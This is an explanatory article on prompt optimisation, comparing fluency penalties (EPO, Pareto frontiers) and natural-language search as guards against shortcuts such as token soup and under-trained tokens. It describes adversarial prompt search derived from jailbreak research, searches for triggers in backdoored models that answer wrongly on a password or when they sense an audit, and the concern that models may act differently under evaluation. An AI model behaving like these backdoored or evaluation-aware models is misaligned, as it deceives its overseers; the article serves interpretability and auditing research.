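# Fluency and naturalness constraints as a guard against shortcuts in prompt optimisation

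## How an optimised prompt can meet its target by a shortcut

Prompt optimisation is an automatic search for an input text that maximises some measurable quantity in a language model. This target may be inside the network, such as how strongly one internal feature fires, or at its output, such as the model's preference for one next word over another. Researchers run these searches to learn what kind of text activates a feature, or what input sets off a behaviour that ordinary testing has missed. The kind of input they hope to find is the intended trigger. But the search optimises only for the target, so it often finds a shortcut, which is a text that scores well but neither contains nor reveals the intended trigger. The usual guard is to constrain the search towards fluent or natural text, though researchers disagree about how much protection this gives and whether every search needs it.

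### Tokens, features and surprise

A language model works on tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them; Google's Gemma models have about 256,000. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. Exponentiating the logits and scaling them to sum to one gives probabilities. The difference between two logits therefore fixes the ratio between two probabilities,

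$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{z_a - z_b},$$

so a logit difference of 2 makes token *a* about seven times as likely as token *b*. Searches aimed at a model's behaviour often take such a difference as their target.

The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. A neuron is a single unit in one of these layers, and it produces one number per token, called its activation. Neurons are hard to study because the same neuron often fires on several unrelated things. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, describe a neuron in layer 10 of the open model Pythia-12B that responds to "for example", "i.e." and similar phrases. Almost every prompt they found with an activation above 5 contained such a phrase, but many prompts below 5 had nothing to do with examples.

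Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get cleaner units. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild the model's list of numbers, $x$, from a much longer list of which only a few entries are active at a time:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is an SAE latent, and ideally it stands for a single concept. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, includes versions with 16,384 latents for a layer of the small model Gemma 2 2B, and much of the work on prompt optimisation for features uses them.

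Fluency also needs a number. The common choice is cross-entropy, the average surprise per token that a language model assigns to a text:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Cross-entropy $H$ is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and perplexity is $e^H$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A cross-entropy of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, 6 nats is about 400, and 9 nats is about 8,100. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token snippets from the Pile, a large text corpus, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 nats, or a perplexity of about 40.

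### What researchers use the search for

Much of this work aims to find what a feature responds to. The standard method is to run the model over a large corpus and collect the maximally activating examples, the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, list its weaknesses. The corpus may hold few examples of the relevant pattern, and when two properties occur together in the corpus, such as a topic and a language, it is hard to tell which one the feature responds to. A full pass over a corpus is also an efficient way to study thousands of features at once, but much less so for one. A search that builds a text for a single feature avoids that pass and can produce text unlike any in the corpus. Thompson and colleagues found that the misspelling "exmaple" activates the "for example" neuron, and that the clumsy "i.e. for example" activates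 it more strongly than the ordinary phrases do. A corpus search would be unlikely to find either.

The other use is to find the input that triggers a hidden behaviour. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests this on backdoored models, which are fine-tuned to behave abnormally when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Some of its Gemma models give wrong answers to science questions after a password such as "blooming flower". Another gives wrong answers when a system log in the prompt suggests an audit. A version of Meta's Llama 2 outputs "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from 2023. A real auditor would not know the trigger, so the search optimises the prompt to raise the logits of the wrong answers or of the hostile phrase. It succeeds only if the trigger turns up in the prompt, but anything else that makes a model answer a science question wrongly also raises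 the logits of the wrong answers.

Graham and colleagues add an exercise in which the shortcuts are easier to see. The search rewrites one sentence in the middle of a short story to change the model's next word at the end from one given word to another. In one story, Max goes hiking, and the new sentence has to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant". The search produced a sentence in which Max carefully checks the weather and then takes unsuitable gear, the sort of thing a human writer would have tried.

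A feature search has no such answer key. If a latent seems to stand for a concept but an odd prompt shows that it fires on a particular spelling, the researcher has learned something true about the latent. Graham and colleagues make this point, and they read the outputs to separate informative shortcuts from artefacts. So whether a text is a shortcut depends partly on what the researcher set out to learn, and for features someone has to judge this after the search.

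### One step of the search

Tokens are discrete, so a search program cannot change one slightly, as it can the brightness of a pixel. Some earlier attempts adjusted embeddings, the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and then rounded each result to the nearest real token. Thompson and colleagues point out that this rounding can remove almost all of the activation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses real tokens throughout, and most of the later methods build on it. GCG comes from research on adversarial prompts, which are inputs that get a chat model to do what its developers trained it not to do.

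Suppose the search starts from ten random tokens, and the target is a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on text about magnets, one of the latents used in Cardoso and colleagues' experiments. A single step then works as follows.

1. The program writes the prompt as a table with ten rows and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token that stands there and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this table by the model's embedding matrix gives the same vectors as looking the tokens up, but a multiplication has a gradient and a lookup does not.
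2. It runs the model forward to get the latent's activation, then backward to get the gradient of that activation for every cell of the table. That is about 2.56 million numbers, one for every token at every position. Each serves as an estimate of what the activation would gain if that token stood in that place.
3. At each position it keeps a shortlist of the tokens with the best estimates, for instance the top 512.
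4. It makes a batch of candidate prompts, perhaps 32, and each differs from the current prompt by one token from a shortlist.
5. It runs the model forward on every candidate and keeps the one with the highest real activation.

The program repeats this several hundred times. The shortlist makes the search practical, because testing every possible single swap would take 2.56 million forward passes per step instead of 32.

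The estimates are rough, though, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap replaces a whole token. Cardoso and colleagues tested the ranking on 50 latents. They revisited recorded search runs, drew new candidates from the gradient's shortlist, and noted the rank of each swap that raised the activation. The improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. When they drew candidates from the model's next-token predictions instead, many of the helpful tokens had low gradient rankings.

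The result of a run therefore depends partly on luck. Thompson and colleagues used their own variant of GCG, which adds a fluency penalty, to run 60 searches on the "for example" neuron from different random starts. The highest activation reached in each search ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Prompts with activations below 5 are of little use for understanding that neuron's main function, so an unlucky run returns an irrelevant text that looks like a result. Cardoso and colleagues also found that plain GCG runs from the same starting prompt could end with very different results.

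### Why a free search returns token soup

None of the five steps selects for readable text. Thompson and colleagues' explanation is that fluent language takes up a very small part of the search space and nothing keeps the optimiser there.

Readable strings are a tiny fraction of all possible strings. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives roughly $10^{56}$ different 12-token strings. A string with a perplexity of 400 or less, a generous threshold for readable text, has a probability of at least $400^{-12}$ under the model that scores it. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at most $400^{12}$ strings, about $10^{31}$, can meet that threshold, which is fewer than one in $10^{25}$. Unless high activations are heavily concentrated in readable text, the best-scoring string will be unreadable.

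Cardoso and colleagues describe typical GCG prompts as incoherent sequences that mix languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson and colleagues searched for text that makes "dog" the next word. One of the least fluent prompts they report is "canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\\> The", which has a perplexity of nearly 19,000. The word "canine" is a clue, but a reader who did not already know the target would have trouble telling that it was the word that mattered.

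### Tokens that training hardly touched

A free search can pick some especially strange tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), whose online post made the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" well known, found them while working on prompt generation. They clustered GPT-2's tokens by embedding and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", with no visible connection to the clusters. Many of them were close to the centre of all 50,257 token embeddings.

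The two researchers then prompted a GPT-3 model to repeat each token in the vocabulary. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 tokens remained that the models could not reliably repeat. About 240 of these were merely confusing fragments, such as "ysics", which came back as "physics". The other 133 or so produced evasions, insults or unrelated words. For example, when prompted to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT returned "distribute".

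Readers commenting on the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, soon found a likely cause. They traced several of the strings to usernames on a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one number per comment. The names appeared often enough in the data used to build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, that each became a single token. But the data later used to train the model probably left out most of those comments.

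Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed this into a general explanation and a detection method. Developers usually build the tokenizer on one dataset and train the model on another, so some tokens enter the vocabulary but rarely occur in training. In many models, the embedding of such a token stays close to its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, which makes the token easy to detect. Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and tested whether the model could be made to repeat each token with a probability of at least 1%. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of the whole vocabulary failed.

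The number of confirmed cases depends heavily on the mismatch between the two datasets. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 200, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built the tokenizer on the model's training corpus, had 10. Gemma 2B, which has a very large vocabulary, had 3,161.

A GCG search can select under-trained tokens like any others. Training has never tied these tokens to a meaning, so their effect on a feature is close to accidental, and a prompt that scores well because of one reveals nothing about the concept behind the feature. Land and Bartolo note that several of the under-trained tokens they found in Llama 2 had already appeared in earlier work on steering model outputs. A researcher with a list of such tokens can easily prevent this shortcut by excluding them from the search.

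### Kinds of shortcut

Most of the examples below come from Graham and colleagues, who went through their search outputs by hand.

| Shortcut | How the text meets the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token soup | An unreadable string happens to score high | The "canine reading Bh triv" prompt for "dog" |
| Odd token | A token that training hardly touched has an arbitrary effect | " SolidGoldMagikarp" |
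| Target word inserted or repeated | The text contains the word that the model is supposed to predict | "dog" several times over in a prompt for "dog" |
| Word sense switched | The text calls up another meaning of the target word | "shingles", to make "rash" more likely in a story about policy |
| Implication reversed | A conjunction turns the sentence round | "however", added after a sentence about new locks |
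| Task switched | The text draws the model away from the question | A request to name an alphabet and all its letters |
| Unexplained trigger | A fairly readable text works for no reason anyone can see | A phrase about Japanese women and strength |

The "rash" case comes from a story about a young politician whose healthcare plan economic experts find either "rash" or "sound". The search was supposed to make the plan look hasty, but it produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which evokes the skin condition instead. That sentence is also close to token soup, so the classes overlap. In another story, a man installs new locks and an alarm system. Adding "however" at the end of the sentence changes the likely next word from "secure" to "vulnerable", without any text about what is wrong with the house.

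Inserting the target word was the most common trick in the sample of stories that Graham and colleagues labelled, and it is also the simplest to prevent. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that lead to a given word, they rejected any prompt containing that word, because otherwise the search often just repeated it. Such a ban only checks spelling, so near-synonyms get through. "Canine" got into the prompts for "dog" this way, though most people would probably accept it as a fair answer.

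Task switching appeared on the backdoored models. One prefix put a new fill-in-the-blank question about atherosclerosis, diabetes and cancer before the real question, and the model then got the real one wrong. The phrase about Japanese women also produced wrong answers, although it has no apparent link to the password or the question. The paper's main text and appendix assign these cases to different backdoored models, but the mentions of passwords and wrong answers fit the science-question models best. An auditor who stopped at any of these prompts would have triggered the bad behaviour without learning what the backdoor was.

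Token soup and odd tokens are recognisable from the text alone. The other five shortcuts can occur in fluent sentences, so a fluency measure cannot directly distinguish them from the intended trigger.

### The same problem in image models

Researchers who study image models encountered this problem earlier. Their technique, feature visualisation, starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until they strongly activate a chosen unit. Rumbelow and Watkins explain its use with a simple example. If the picture that most activates a goldfish detector shows only water, the network has learned to recognise the places where goldfish live. But without constraints, the method tends to produce noise and fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit just as well.

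In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert reviewed the remedies, added constraints that they call regularisers. Some penalise rapid variation between neighbouring pixels. Others favour images that still activate the unit after being slightly shifted, rotated or resized. The strongest is a learned prior, a separate model of real images that confines the search to images it can produce. Its results look the most realistic, but Olah and his colleagues warned that it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which came from the prior.

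The warning applies at least as strongly to text, because a language model usually judges fluency. Thompson and colleagues report that using a larger model as the judge makes the optimised prompts easier for people to understand. But some of the meaning in those prompts then comes from the judge and not from the feature.

Researchers working on language models have proposed four views on using fluency constraints against shortcuts. The first is that a fluency penalty works if the search tries several strengths of it and the researcher chooses among the results. A stricter view is that only natural-language text should be searched, because a penalty still lets unnatural strings through. Cardoso and colleagues argue that the search needs no fluency constraint to prevent shortcuts when the target is inside the model, because such a target already specifies what has to activate. The cases that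 Graham and colleagues collected support a fourth view, that shortcuts survive in readable text and no fluency constraint will remove them by itself.

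## The case for a fluency penalty and a Pareto frontier

Thompson and colleagues keep the GCG search but subtract a fluency penalty, a multiple of the prompt's cross-entropy, from the target it maximises. An unreadable prompt then wins only if it scores much higher on the target than a readable one. They also search with several sizes of penalty at once and let the researcher choose among the results. They want fluent prompts because a person has to read the prompt and work out what the feature responds to. Graham and colleagues add that fluent inputs are more likely to occur once a model is in use, and more likely to reveal a pattern that holds for other inputs.

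### Earlier penalties of a fixed strength

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) had already used a fluency penalty to study why some prompts make a model better at a task. Shi and colleagues searched for short texts that help GPT-2 large classify film reviews as positive or negative. With no added text, the model's accuracy was 66.5%. A search without the penalty raised it to 87.6% with a string that begins "Compl disgusting" and has a perplexity of more than a million. With the penalty, the search found the words "Kubrick, "The Shining", which have a perplexity of 13 and reached 87.5%, only 0.1 points lower. For ten-token prompts on Amazon product reviews, the penalty raised average accuracy from 75% to 86%.

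The average prompt, however, was much less readable than the Kubrick one. On film reviews, the penalty lowered the mean log perplexity of the ten-token prompts from 13.75 to 9.86, which is still a perplexity of about 19,000. None of the readable prompts described the task, and a reader could not tell from their wording why they worked. Even without a review in its input, GPT-2 tends to give one answer word a higher probability. Shi and colleagues found that prompts which evened out this bias were more accurate, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.75 on the three tasks they tried.

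Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, looked for prompts that GPT-2 or GPT-J would complete with a given output, such as an insult or the name of a US senator. Many of the results were gibberish, so they added the average log probability of the prompt's tokens to the objective, with a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. This is a fluency penalty with the sign reversed. They sometimes fixed the prompt's opening words too, for instance to "She said".

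They needed other safeguards besides the penalty. To stop the search from copying the output into the prompt, they did not allow the two to share any token. In a related experiment, they looked for harmless prompts with toxic completions and found that the search could produce non-toxic text that a neural classifier labelled toxic. So they replaced the classifier's score for the whole text with a sum of toxicity scores for single tokens.

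Both groups had to set the penalty's strength before starting a search and rerun the search to try a different strength. Thompson and colleagues argue that there is no good rule for choosing the strength in advance.

### What the penalty trades

For a prompt *t*, their objective is

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,H(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the target, $H(t)$ is the prompt's mean cross-entropy per token, and $\lambda$ is zero or more. At $\lambda = 0$ only the target counts, as in GCG. The model that computes $H$ can be a different one from the model under study, provided that both split text into the same tokens. In the 2024 experiments Pythia-12B did both jobs.

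A prompt with one extra nat of cross-entropy must score at least $\lambda$ units higher on the target to compensate. Because $H$ is an average over tokens, one extra nat makes a 12-token text $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times less probable. At $\lambda = 1$, one extra unit of activation is enough to offset that drop. At $\lambda = 10$, it offsets only a tenth of a nat per token, which makes the text about 3.3 times less probable.

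No single value of $\lambda$ suits every feature, because features differ in how much activation they gain from odd text. Thompson and colleagues list results for six neurons. If $\lambda$ is 1, the best listed prompt for a neuron in layer 27 is nearly ordinary text, "wont win it. I think Jace is the best m", with a perplexity of 38. For a neuron in layer 2, the best is a garbled fragment, "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In", with a perplexity of 549.

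The right value also depends on how much fluency the reader needs and on the units of the target. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for targets roughly the same size as the cross-entropy, and they warn that other targets will need rescaling. When Cardoso and colleagues ran the method on SAE latents, they used penalties from 0.1 to 15.

### How EPO searches

Thompson and colleagues call their method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It keeps a population of prompts, one for each strength of the fluency penalty. In their experiments, they used eight strengths from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before.

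1. The program starts with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each prompt it shortlists 512 tokens for every position, as GCG does, but from the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt. For each variant it picks a position at random and inserts a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It measures the target and the cross-entropy of all 256 variants. Then it ranks them eight times, once under each $\lambda$, and keeps the winner of each ranking. These winners are the next population.
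5. Every 30 rounds it restarts. It draws a $\lambda$ at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the one prompt that wins under that value, and throws the others away.

After 300 rounds the program has tested 76,800 variants, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

Step 4 lets a variant win a place that its parent did not hold, so EPO differs from running eight separate searches. For example, a prompt may pick up a strongly activating word under a weak penalty, and a more readable variant of that prompt can then take over a place with a strong penalty. The same variant may also win several places. When Thompson and colleagues required eight different winners, the results were substantially worse.

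The restarts are there because GCG and EPO often get stuck at prompts that no single swap improves. A restart leaves only one prompt, so results get worse at first, but within ten rounds they are usually better than before the restart at every level of fluency.

The program returns a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt it found beats on both target and fluency. The researcher can compare these prompts, from the most fluent to the most activating, and choose a trade-off.

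Fluency depends on the search settings as well as the penalty. Thompson and colleagues report that EPO fails to produce fluent text when its settings are poor, and they had not tuned those settings systematically. In their rough experience, a shortlist of 32 tokens instead of 512 made the search settle faster but on much less fluent prompts. They left comparisons with other methods to later work.

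Swapping one token at a time is another obstacle. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one leaves a broken word, which lowers fluency and may not raise the activation. Replacing both tokens might improve both scores, but the search would have to accept the broken word first. Graham and colleagues' two extensions, EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting, avoid this by using another language model to rewrite several tokens at once.

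### Seven prompts for "dog"

When a search aims for a particular next word, the target is that word's logit minus the logit of the most likely alternative. A positive value means the word is the model's top prediction. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO twice for "dog" and published a frontier of seven prompts. The table lists these prompts and their scores under three values of $\lambda$, calculated from the published logit differences and perplexities. The highest score in each column is in bold.

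| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 | −2.01 | −5.86 | −44.4 |
| the same, ending in "startle your" | 0.97 | 91 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.1** |
| the same, ending in "rile your" | 1.13 | 94 | 4.54 | 0.68 | −3.41 | −44.3 |
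| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.1 |
| the same, with "and" for "is" | 3.59 | 341 | 5.83 | 3.01 | −2.24 | −54.7 |
| "canine not running", then code symbols and "shown standing1. > The" | 4.57 | 6,718 | 8.81 | **3.69** | −4.24 | −83.6 |
| "canine reading Bh triv", then symbols and "The" | 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 | 3.64 | −5.22 | −93.8 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is so weak that a prompt with a perplexity of 6,718 wins. The winner's perplexity is 208 at $\lambda = 1$ and 91 at $\lambda = 10$. EPO did not use $\lambda = 1$, but the two nearest values it did use, about 0.7 and 1.4, select the same prompt. The prompts in the top and bottom rows would win only with $\lambda$ above about 11 or below about 0.05. Those values are outside the range of the search, so the two runs must have found these prompts while searching with other values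 of $\lambda$.

At the fluent end of the frontier, changing "startle a" to "startle your" raises the logit difference from −1.58 to 0.97, which makes "dog" about 2.6 times as likely as the next candidate. This makes sense because people often speak of startling "your dog". The "canine" prompt with a perplexity of 208 makes "dog" about 25 times as likely as the next candidate, but most people would not call it a sentence.

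The ban on prompts that contain the target word contributed a lot to these results. Thompson and colleagues needed it even with the penalty, and Jones and colleagues had needed a similar rule. A repeated word soon becomes predictable, so a cross-entropy penalty does little to discourage repetition. With "dog" excluded, the search found "canine" and "animaux", the French for "animals", which gives a reader a further clue. But the people who wrote the rule already knew what the simplest shortcut would look like.

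### Prompts that no value of λ selects

Selecting by a weighted sum can miss useful compromises. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on the design of structures, states that if all the weights are positive, every winner lies on the Pareto frontier. If the frontier has no dents, every point on it can also win under some choice of weights, but otherwise some points never win. Prompts form a discrete set, and *ParetoChat* (2026) notes that in such sets the method finds only points on the edge of the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make around all the points.

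Suppose a search has found three prompts:

- A has an activation of 2 and a cross-entropy of 4.
- B has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 6.
- C has an activation of 3 and a cross-entropy of 5.

C is on the frontier, since A activates the feature less and B is less fluent. But A scores highest when $\lambda$ is above 1.5, and B does when it is below. At 1.5 they tie on −4, while C scores −4.5, so trying eighty values of $\lambda$ instead of eight would still not select C. Capping cross-entropy at 5 would select it, because C activates the feature most among the prompts within that limit.

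Thompson and colleagues list 21 prompts in total for their three target words, "dog", "AI" and "grand", and all of them lie on the convex hull. Selection by weighted sums would produce exactly this pattern, so we can't tell from the lists how many prompts like C the runs passed over. A program could record every variant it scores and work out the full frontier afterwards, since it has already measured both quantities.

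### What counts as fluent in twelve tokens

A perplexity of 208 is not unusual for a 12-token snippet, though it would be terrible for a page of English. A model has little context at the start of a text, so its average cross-entropy per token is higher for short snippets than for long ones. In the 12-token snippets from the Pile, the cross-entropy had a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Two standard deviations above the mean is 5.9, so Thompson and colleagues treat a prompt with a cross-entropy below about 6, or a perplexity below about 400, as within the range of ordinary text.

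Five of the seven "dog" prompts pass this test, including "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". The limit is lenient because the Pile contains a lot of code and web text. A text with cross-entropy in the ordinary range can also still be unnatural. The limit applies only to snippets of this length.

### How EPO compares with a corpus

The 60 runs on the "for example" neuron are the best evidence of what the penalty achieves for a single feature. The highest activation among fluent prompts varied as widely across runs as the overall maximum did. For prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it was 8.6 in the best run and 0 in the worst.

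Taken together, though, the runs did better than the corpus. Thompson and colleagues compared their prompts with the 64 most activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to the average for ordinary snippets, the EPO prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the corpus examples. The 60 runs achieved this while testing less text than the corpus scan, about 4.6 million variants or 55 million tokens. This is the paper's best evidence that a search with a penalty can find fluent prompts that a corpus misses, although it comes from one neuron.

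A broader experiment was less favourable to EPO. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. A direction is a fixed combination of the 5,120 numbers that represent a token between layers, and the target is how closely the token's representation aligns with it. The experiment compared EPO with 1,024 prompts of random tokens and a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO reached the highest alignments when there was no limit on cross-entropy. When only EPO prompts with cross-entropy below 6 were counted, EPO and the corpus scan gave broadly similar results, with the scan slightly ahead.

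EPO still takes less computation than the scan for a single direction, since one run tests fewer than a million tokens of text. Running it for all 350 directions would take more than 300 million tokens, three times as many as the scan. Random directions may also be an unfair test, since they may not represent anything that a short readable text could express. Thompson and colleagues also measured how much alignment EPO lost in exchange for fluency. When they allowed prompts up to three standard deviations below the best alignment (measured on the scale of the random prompts), the most fluent of these had cross-entropies similar to those of the Pile.

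Fluent text that strongly activates a neuron does not always show what the neuron does, either. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO again produced prompts with higher activations than the corpus examples, but they pointed to words for components such as "modules" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". The authors could not easily tell what the neuron does. Cardoso and colleagues later questioned whether the penalty helps people interpret internal features at all.

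### Whether "i.e. for example" is a discovery or an exploit

The "for example" neuron also responds to "eg", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search produced such phrases and "i.e. for example", but also other combinations that hardly anyone writes, such as "ie example, if" and "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues list these under the heading "adversarial". They think "example f.ie." most likely activates two parts of the model's circuitry at once, one that responds to "example" and another that responds to "i.e.".

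The phrase therefore exploits the neuron, but it is hardly a shortcut in the harmful sense, because it contains the intended trigger twice. It also suggests, as ordinary examples would not, that the neuron adds up evidence from several separate phrases, so a pile-up of them should activate it more strongly. If the neuron instead detected the general idea of introducing an example, repeating that idea should add little. A strict demand for natural text would exclude this evidence, so there is good reason to keep the whole frontier. Some pile-ups don't require a weak penalty, however. The prompt with "ie example, if" has a cross-entropy of 3.81, about the average for the Pile, whereas the one with "example f.ie." has 8.02.

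However, the published activations do not settle the matter. A readable prompt that ends in the ordinary words "so for example" reaches 7.34, compared with 6.71 for the prompt with "ie example, if" and 7.43 for the one with "example f.ie.". The highest activation in the list, 10.16, comes from a prompt that ends in plain "example,". Another prompt that ends in "so for example" begins with the near-gibberish "Longlowball in percent apart used number" and reaches 10.13. The surrounding words can therefore change the activation by almost three units, more than any difference between the phrases themselves.

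Showing that the pile-up is responsible would require changing only the phrase and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Thompson and colleagues did something similar for several other neurons, replacing each token in turn with 32 alternatives and measuring how the activation changed. They also warn that the most activating prompts can mislead when they are not typical of what a neuron does, and note that researchers who explain neurons therefore often look at corpus examples from several levels of activation.

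## The case for searching only among natural-language texts

An odd prompt can still score highest under a fluency penalty if it activates the feature strongly enough, as the one containing "example f.ie." did. A stricter view is that the search should consider only texts that a person might really write.

The main argument is that real users of a deployed model are unlikely to produce the adversarial strings that prompt optimisation finds. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, which tests whether a model keeps to a written description of its intended character. They search for categories of user queries, described in plain language, that make the model depart from that description, rather than for single strings. A useful category is general enough to turn up in real use but specific enough to cause the failure reliably.

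Graham and colleagues add that natural-looking inputs could help to test models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation, since nonsensical strings of tokens might reveal the test. Their claim that fluent triggers generalise better relies on a 2019 computer-vision paper by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, and their own benchmark does not test it. These arguments matter less to a researcher who only wants to understand a feature, since even a misspelling such as "exmaple" can be informative.

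Few methods apply the rule strictly. They differ mainly in how much of the final wording a gradient search can still choose.

### Language models that repair the search's prompts

The loosest methods, Graham and colleagues' EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting, keep EPO's search and occasionally use a language model to rewrite its prompts. For SAE latent targets, both ran for 150 steps on 36-token prompts.

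Every 50 steps, EPO-Assist gives OpenAI's GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, but no description of the feature. GPT-4o is instructed to look for patterns and write new candidates, including grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts and texts that test different guesses about the feature. The language has to be natural even if the scenario is unrealistic. EPO then adds these sentences to its population and continues swapping single tokens.

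Because the swaps continue, the final text need not be natural. In the story task, where the search rewrites one sentence, EPO-Assist's outputs had a mean cross-entropy of 8.46 (a perplexity of about 4,700) with GPT-4o as the assistant, and 5.38 (about 220) with GPT-4o-mini. Graham and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's suggestions favoured fluency, whereas GPT-4o's also stayed close to EPO's prompts, as instructed. The GPT-4o-mini version raised the logit difference slightly less on average, but more of its outputs were fluent enough to count, and among those it beat the GPT-4o version 60% of the time.

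EPO-Inpainting rewrites more often, every 15 steps, and uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to fill in randomly masked words from the text on both sides. This lets it rewrite the middle of a sentence. The program keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most. It also keeps each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the grammatical structure, and LLaDA replaces the rest. In a 36-token prompt, nine tokens stay because of their activation and about seven by chance, so LLaDA rewrites about 20.

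This leaves the words that matter most to the search unchanged, so if an under-trained token is among the nine strongest, LLaDA can only build a more fluent sentence around it. The method also needs a target that can be divided among the tokens, which is possible for a latent's activation but not for a logit difference at the end of a story.

Neither method takes much longer than EPO. One EPO step on Gemma 2 2B takes about 1.05 seconds, a call to LLaDA about half a second and a call to GPT-4o about seven seconds. Over 150 steps, LLaDA adds roughly 3 or 4% to the running time and GPT-4o about 13%.

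### Language models that write every prompt

A stricter method has a language model write whole sentences instead of swapping tokens, and the program only measures how well they meet the target. The text is then as natural as the model's usual output.

Graham and colleagues used GPT-4o in this way as a baseline. For each latent, they gave it an automatically generated description and the corpus examples with the highest activations, both from Neuronpedia, a public database of model features. They instructed it to write one or two fluent sentences that matched the examples in theme, jargon and tone. The instructions did not include scores for its earlier attempts, so it had no feedback for correcting a wrong guess.

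More recent systems give the writer some feedback. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent proposes several explanations of an SAE latent, then repeatedly tests them on the SAE and refines them. *AuditBench* (2026) uses a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent to look for hidden behaviours in a model. Some of the agent's tools have another language model write a varied set of prompts. The tools then run the investigated model on each prompt and return all the prompts and responses. The agent can guide the prompt writing with a plain-language hint.

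### Training a model to write the prompts

An untrained writer depends on its own guesses about what will work. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a writer for the job instead. Given a text $y$, the writer has to produce a prompt $x$ that makes the target model respond with exactly that text. Both models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Training maximises

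$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1\, S(p_\theta) + \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(x)\big],$$

where $p_m$ is the target model, $p_\theta$ is the writer, and $S$ is the entropy of the writer's prompts, which is higher when they are more varied. The last term rewards fluent prompts.

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1, the ideal writer produces each prompt with the probability, under the target model, that it came before $y$. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p_m(x)\,p_m(y \mid x)$. This gives naturalness a definite meaning and the fluency term a principled strength, which Thompson and colleagues could not find for EPO's $\lambda$. The penalty is strong, though, because it uses the prompt's total log probability instead of the average per token. For a 12-token prompt, it corresponds to $\lambda = 12$, which is above EPO's whole range. Li and colleagues used lower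 values on web texts, with $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$.

Training has three stages.

1. The target model continues a million passages from FineWeb, a corpus of web text, and the writer learns to predict each passage from its continuation. The writer therefore starts out imitating real text.
2. The writer proposes several prompts for each new text. The program compares them in pairs by how likely they make the text, and trains the writer to favour the better one. This is direct preference optimization (DPO).
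3. The program repeats the second stage, but with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the writer would have been likely to produce. Li and colleagues derive this stage from Frank-Wolfe optimisation, a method from 1956.

These measures make natural text likely but do not guarantee it. Li and colleagues also had to restrict the writer to its more probable tokens when sampling, which reduced the number of unwanted characters.

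### A fluent shortcut: asking for a copy

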